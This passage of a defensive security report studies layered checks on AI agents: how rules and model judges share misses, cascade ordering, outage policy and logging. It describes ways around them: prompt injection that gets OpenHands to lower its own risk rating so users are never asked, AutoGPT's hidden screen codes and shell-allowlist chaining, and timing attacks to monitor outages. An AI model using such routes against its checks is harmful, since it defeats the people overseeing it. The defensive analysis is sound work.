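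*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for checks on agents' actions. Yang used 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a system should block, to compare a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for patterns with several language models acting as judges. The table shows results for the rules and three of Anthropic's models.

| Pair | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Equivalent independent layers |
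|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 1.8% | 7.7% | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.8% | 1.21 |
| Rules and Haiku | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.13 |

The last column is Yang's own measure. If *P* is the measured rate at which both layers miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, then

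*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*.

Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5% of the actions, and both miss the same 5.2%. Together they give about as much protection as 1.3 independent judges with the same miss rate (ln 0.052 / ln 0.105). The correlation between their misses is about 0.43, while the correlation between the rules' misses and Opus's is close to zero.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. The 95% interval for the rate at which both miss is about 3.5% to 7.4% for Haiku and Opus, and 0.5% to 2.6% for the rules and Opus. But Yang does not claim to have proved that rules and judges are independent. A planned statistical test of independence failed, largely because there were too few joint misses to rule out a moderate dependence.

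Choosing judges from different companies helped surprisingly little. Pairs that included a DeepSeek model were equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.43 independent layers, much like the pairs of Anthropic models. Using a different method or different evidence seems to matter more. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found that adding Anthropic's activation probe to an external classifier helped more than adding a second external classifier, and that the probe shared fewer mistakes with the first classifier. They chose the best weights for each combination on the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, although combinations with the probe did nearly as well with equal weights.

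A layer can be independent of the others and still miss many cases. The rules missed 53% of the cases involving cloud services, which they did not target. Also, no one in Yang's test tried to evade the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judges to catch it.

### Shared causes

The judges' shared misses may reflect similar training, but some attacks are also harder to recognise than others. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how difficulty is measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and checked which harmful requests got past each. No pair failed on the same requests noticeably more often than two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. Among pairs that did not include the strongest safeguard, the difficulty of the request accounted for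 71% of the association between their failures. Shared difficulty is therefore another reason a second model of the same kind may add little.

Layers can also depend on the same weak point in a model. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces 17 families of threats to six underlying mechanisms. One of these, the failure to separate instructions from data, is the main cause of both jailbreaks and prompt injection. This failure could undermine two layers at once in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Kim and colleagues report that OpenHands uses its own language model to rate the risk of each tool call, and requires the user's consent for calls rated high-risk. An injection that takes over the model could presumably also lower the rating, so the user would not be asked for consent.

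Several checks may rely on one trusted record. In the certificate example, the policy code looks up test-04 in the company's inventory. If the approval prompt shows the owner from the same inventory, and an exchange classifier receives it as context, all three checks depend on the same out-of-date record. Content that an agent fetches can also mislead the person approving its actions. AutoGPT, a widely used open-source agent, once printed web content on the operator's screen without removing hidden control codes. A malicious page could use these codes to disguise a command on the screen the approver relied on.

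An administrator account can be another shared cause of failure. If one account can change the classifier's threshold, the policy, the key's permissions and the logs, an attacker who takes it over doesn't have to defeat each layer separately. The intruder at DigiNotar had administrator access to all eight certificate authority servers.

An attacker may also bypass every check, for example through an SSH connection that reaches the signing key directly. A similar flaw in AutoGPT let a malicious web page send commands to the agent as a logged-in user. A classifier that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would then have taken the attacker's commands as that request.

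The software that connects the layers can fail too. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could act as effective jailbreaks even when the classifiers worked. Kim and colleagues warn that one layer can weaken another, for example if a program that cleans up text removes safety instructions that a later check needs.

### Published maps of defences

Surveys of agent security include tables of which defences address which risks. In one, Kim and colleagues list output checks, data-flow tracking, monitoring, human approval, access control and credential management as defences against leaks of private data. For attacks that use up computing resources, they list only monitoring, human approval, and identity and access controls. An entry means somebody has proposed such a defence, so a risk with many entries is not necessarily under control.

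Their study of six real agents is more informative about practice. The three coding agents mostly restrict files and commands and ask users for approval. The three web agents mostly filter pages, restrict addresses and hide credentials. None of the six tracks how untrusted data influences later actions. All of them log their actions, but none automatically checks the logs for suspicious patterns. These products change quickly, so some may have added controls since.

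Kim and colleagues also examined the fixes for five known vulnerabilities in AutoGPT. All of the fixes dealt with consequences, for example by making a configuration file read-only, and left the agent open to the planted instructions that could trigger the damage. Kim and colleagues consider this a gap. But since nobody can reliably stop injections, limiting their consequences is a reasonable priority, provided the limits are complete. One limit was incomplete because AutoGPT checked only the first word of a shell command against its list of permitted commands, so a forbidden command could follow a permitted one on the same line.

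Chu's survey sorts 116 papers by the layer of the agent they concern and by the delay between planting an attack and its effect. The delay can be zero, part of a session, several sessions, or any length, as with a backdoor hidden in a model's weights. Seven of the 28 combinations of layer and delay have no published defence, and researchers have documented attacks in three of those seven. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that work across sessions or lie dormant in a model. However, the sample includes only 18 papers on defences, one person classified them all, and the search left out most vendors' reports. Companies may also have unpublished defences for the seven combinations.

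Xu and colleagues use a different method and reach a compatible conclusion. They rate prompt-level defences as well established and research on the risks of interacting agents as still exploratory.

### Order

Engineers usually put the checks that need the least compute first. This saves little if each check only blocks attacks and passes everything else on, because a filter that blocks 0.1% of traffic leaves 99.9% for the next layer. A cascade saves much more because the layer that needs more compute runs only on what the lighter one flags.

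A cascade changes the arithmetic. Take two layers with miss rates of 10% and 20% and false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, and assume that their errors are independent:

| Arrangement | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer can block | 2% | about 0.3% |
| Both layers must agree to block | 28% | 0.0002% |

The miss rates multiply only in the first arrangement. In the second, a cascade, an attack gets through if either layer misses it, which happens 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% of the time. An operator who uses a cascade should therefore set a low threshold for escalation from the first layer, as Anthropic does with its probe.

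For the company's agent, the information available matters more than computing time. The software can apply fixed rules as soon as the model proposes a call, and should do so before asking a model to judge it. It should ask a person only about calls that pass both checks, because a person may take several minutes to answer. The hash comparison also has to cover the exact data that goes to the HSM. If another program can change the file between the check and the signature, the HSM may sign data that was never checked.

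Some layers change text as well as check it, which affects every layer that runs after them. Alotaibi and Ahmed regard the same seven safeguards in a different order as a different system, and warn that results from one order do not apply to another.

### When a check is unavailable

If a classifier crashes, times out or is overloaded, the system can either *fail closed* (refuse the request) or *fail open* (continue without the check).

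Failing open is riskier than the average miss rate suggests, because an attacker may be able to cause the outage. Suppose the classifier, which misses 5% of attacks, is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. During an outage, the other two layers miss 10% × 20% = 2% of attacks. If attacks arrive at random, the average miss rate over the year rises only from 0.1% to 0.102%. But an attacker who can overload the classifier can time every attack to coincide with an outage, which gives each one a 2% chance of success.

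Failing closed has its own cost. If a request needs five checks, and each is available 99.9% of the time with independent outages, the agent will be unable to work for about 44 hours a year. A sensible policy for the company would depend on the action:

| Action | If a check is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a routine question | Continue with the remaining filters | A wrong answer is usually correctable |
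| Read a ticket | Continue, but bar signing for the rest of the session | The ticket may contain planted instructions |
| Sign a release | Refuse | Nobody can recall the signature once customers have it |
| Renew a certificate on the approved list | Wait and try again | Early renewal leaves at least two weeks |
| Revoke a false certificate | Let an authorised person proceed | Delay leaves the certificate usable |

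In the last row, refusing to revoke a certificate prolongs the danger, even though refusal is normally the safe choice. The company should give emergency revocation power to named people, record each use, and deny the agent access to it.

The same policy should cover the log. If the signing service cannot record a signature, it should not make one, because investigators would have no reliable way to find it later.

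### What to record

To investigate a bad signature, the company needs to follow one request through every layer, so each request should have an identifier that appears in all the logs. The logs should also record the tool call, the file's hash, each layer's score and verdict, the policy version, and the name of anyone who approved the request. They should distinguish a check that passed from one that did not run.

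A company that uses a model as a judge needs to record which version answers every call, because it cannot rely on its tests of one version if it unknowingly uses another. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus, but the service answered 50 of 112 batches with an older one. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was a field naming the model that had answered.

Most systems stop at the first refusal, so later layers never check that attack and the company cannot measure how often the layers catch the same attacks. It could run the remaining checks on a sample of blocked requests without letting them trigger any action. This would show which attacks only one layer catches. The records will contain private data, so the company should remove secrets before storing them, and limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

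### Removing layers and attacking the whole

A layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. Three Anthropic models, used together as judges, failed to stop 32 of the 560 bad actions in Yang's test. Adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge stopped 13 of these, while adding the rules instead stopped 28. Yang then extended the rules to cover cloud services, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the extension caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, so it did not improve the combined system.

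The company can run the same kind of test by giving every layer the same attacks and recording all the verdicts. It then removes one layer at a time and counts how many more attacks get through. A layer whose removal changes nothing may be redundant, but another layer may be blocking the same attacks, and removing both could let many more through. Five layers make only ten pairs, so the company can also test removing each pair.

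A judge's miss rate also depends on how escalations are counted. GPT-5.5 asked for human review of 47 bad actions. Its miss rate was 1.4%, the lowest of any judge, if those requests count as successes, and 9.8% if they count as failures. The actual rate depends on how many of the escalated actions the reviewer refuses. With reviewers who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, it would be about 8.7%.

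A test on fixed examples is still weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker who adapts. Alotaibi and Ahmed demonstrated this on two small open models from 2023. One of their filters blocked every prompt from one type of attack and none from another. Their strongest safeguard, a separate classifier, let through 3% of attacks under their main attack method and 19% under another that used a thirtieth of the search effort.

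The researchers also attacked the assembled system directly. Wherever the data were good enough for a comparison, more attacks succeeded than the separate measurements had predicted. The system also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. The researchers had set each adjustable safeguard to block only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, so a low false positive rate on one kind of traffic did not guarantee a low rate on another. Test prompts of this sort tend to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer false refusals.

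After testing by removal, the company should give skilled attackers the design documents and have them attack a copy of the whole system. They should be free to target administrator accounts, shared records and other routes to the key, as well as the model. The company should also switch off each check in turn and confirm that signing stops.

A very low miss rate is hard to confirm, even with thorough testing. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need 3,000 attacks with no successes to show with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 0.1%.

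### The case against more layers

Every added layer takes time. Five checks of 200 milliseconds, run one after another, add a second to each tool call and half a minute to a task with 30 calls. Running some of them in parallel would shorten the wait.

More layers also mean more refusals, and people look for ways around a system that often blocks their work. An engineer who cannot get a release signed may ask for a direct connection to the HSM, which would remove most of the protection for that key.

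Each layer adds software, settings and administrators, any of which can introduce an error or give an attacker a new way in. A company with a small security team may be better off maintaining three layers properly than eight badly.

Perhaps the greatest danger is that people trust the combined layers more than they should. An approver who believes that four automated checks have already cleared a request may give it less thought. Managers may also give an agent more authority because someone has multiplied the miss rates of four layers and got one in a million. That calculation is invalid if the layers share a weakness, because it assumes they fail independently.

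Whether another layer is worthwhile depends on the attacks that only it would stop. On a public service with a million requests, a new layer that stops one more attack but has a false positive rate of 0.1% would usually not be worth adding, because it would also refuse about 1,000 harmless requests. The company's signing agent handles perhaps 30 releases a month, so a layer with the same false positive rate would block a legitimate release about once in three years, which is acceptable if it stops even one forgery.
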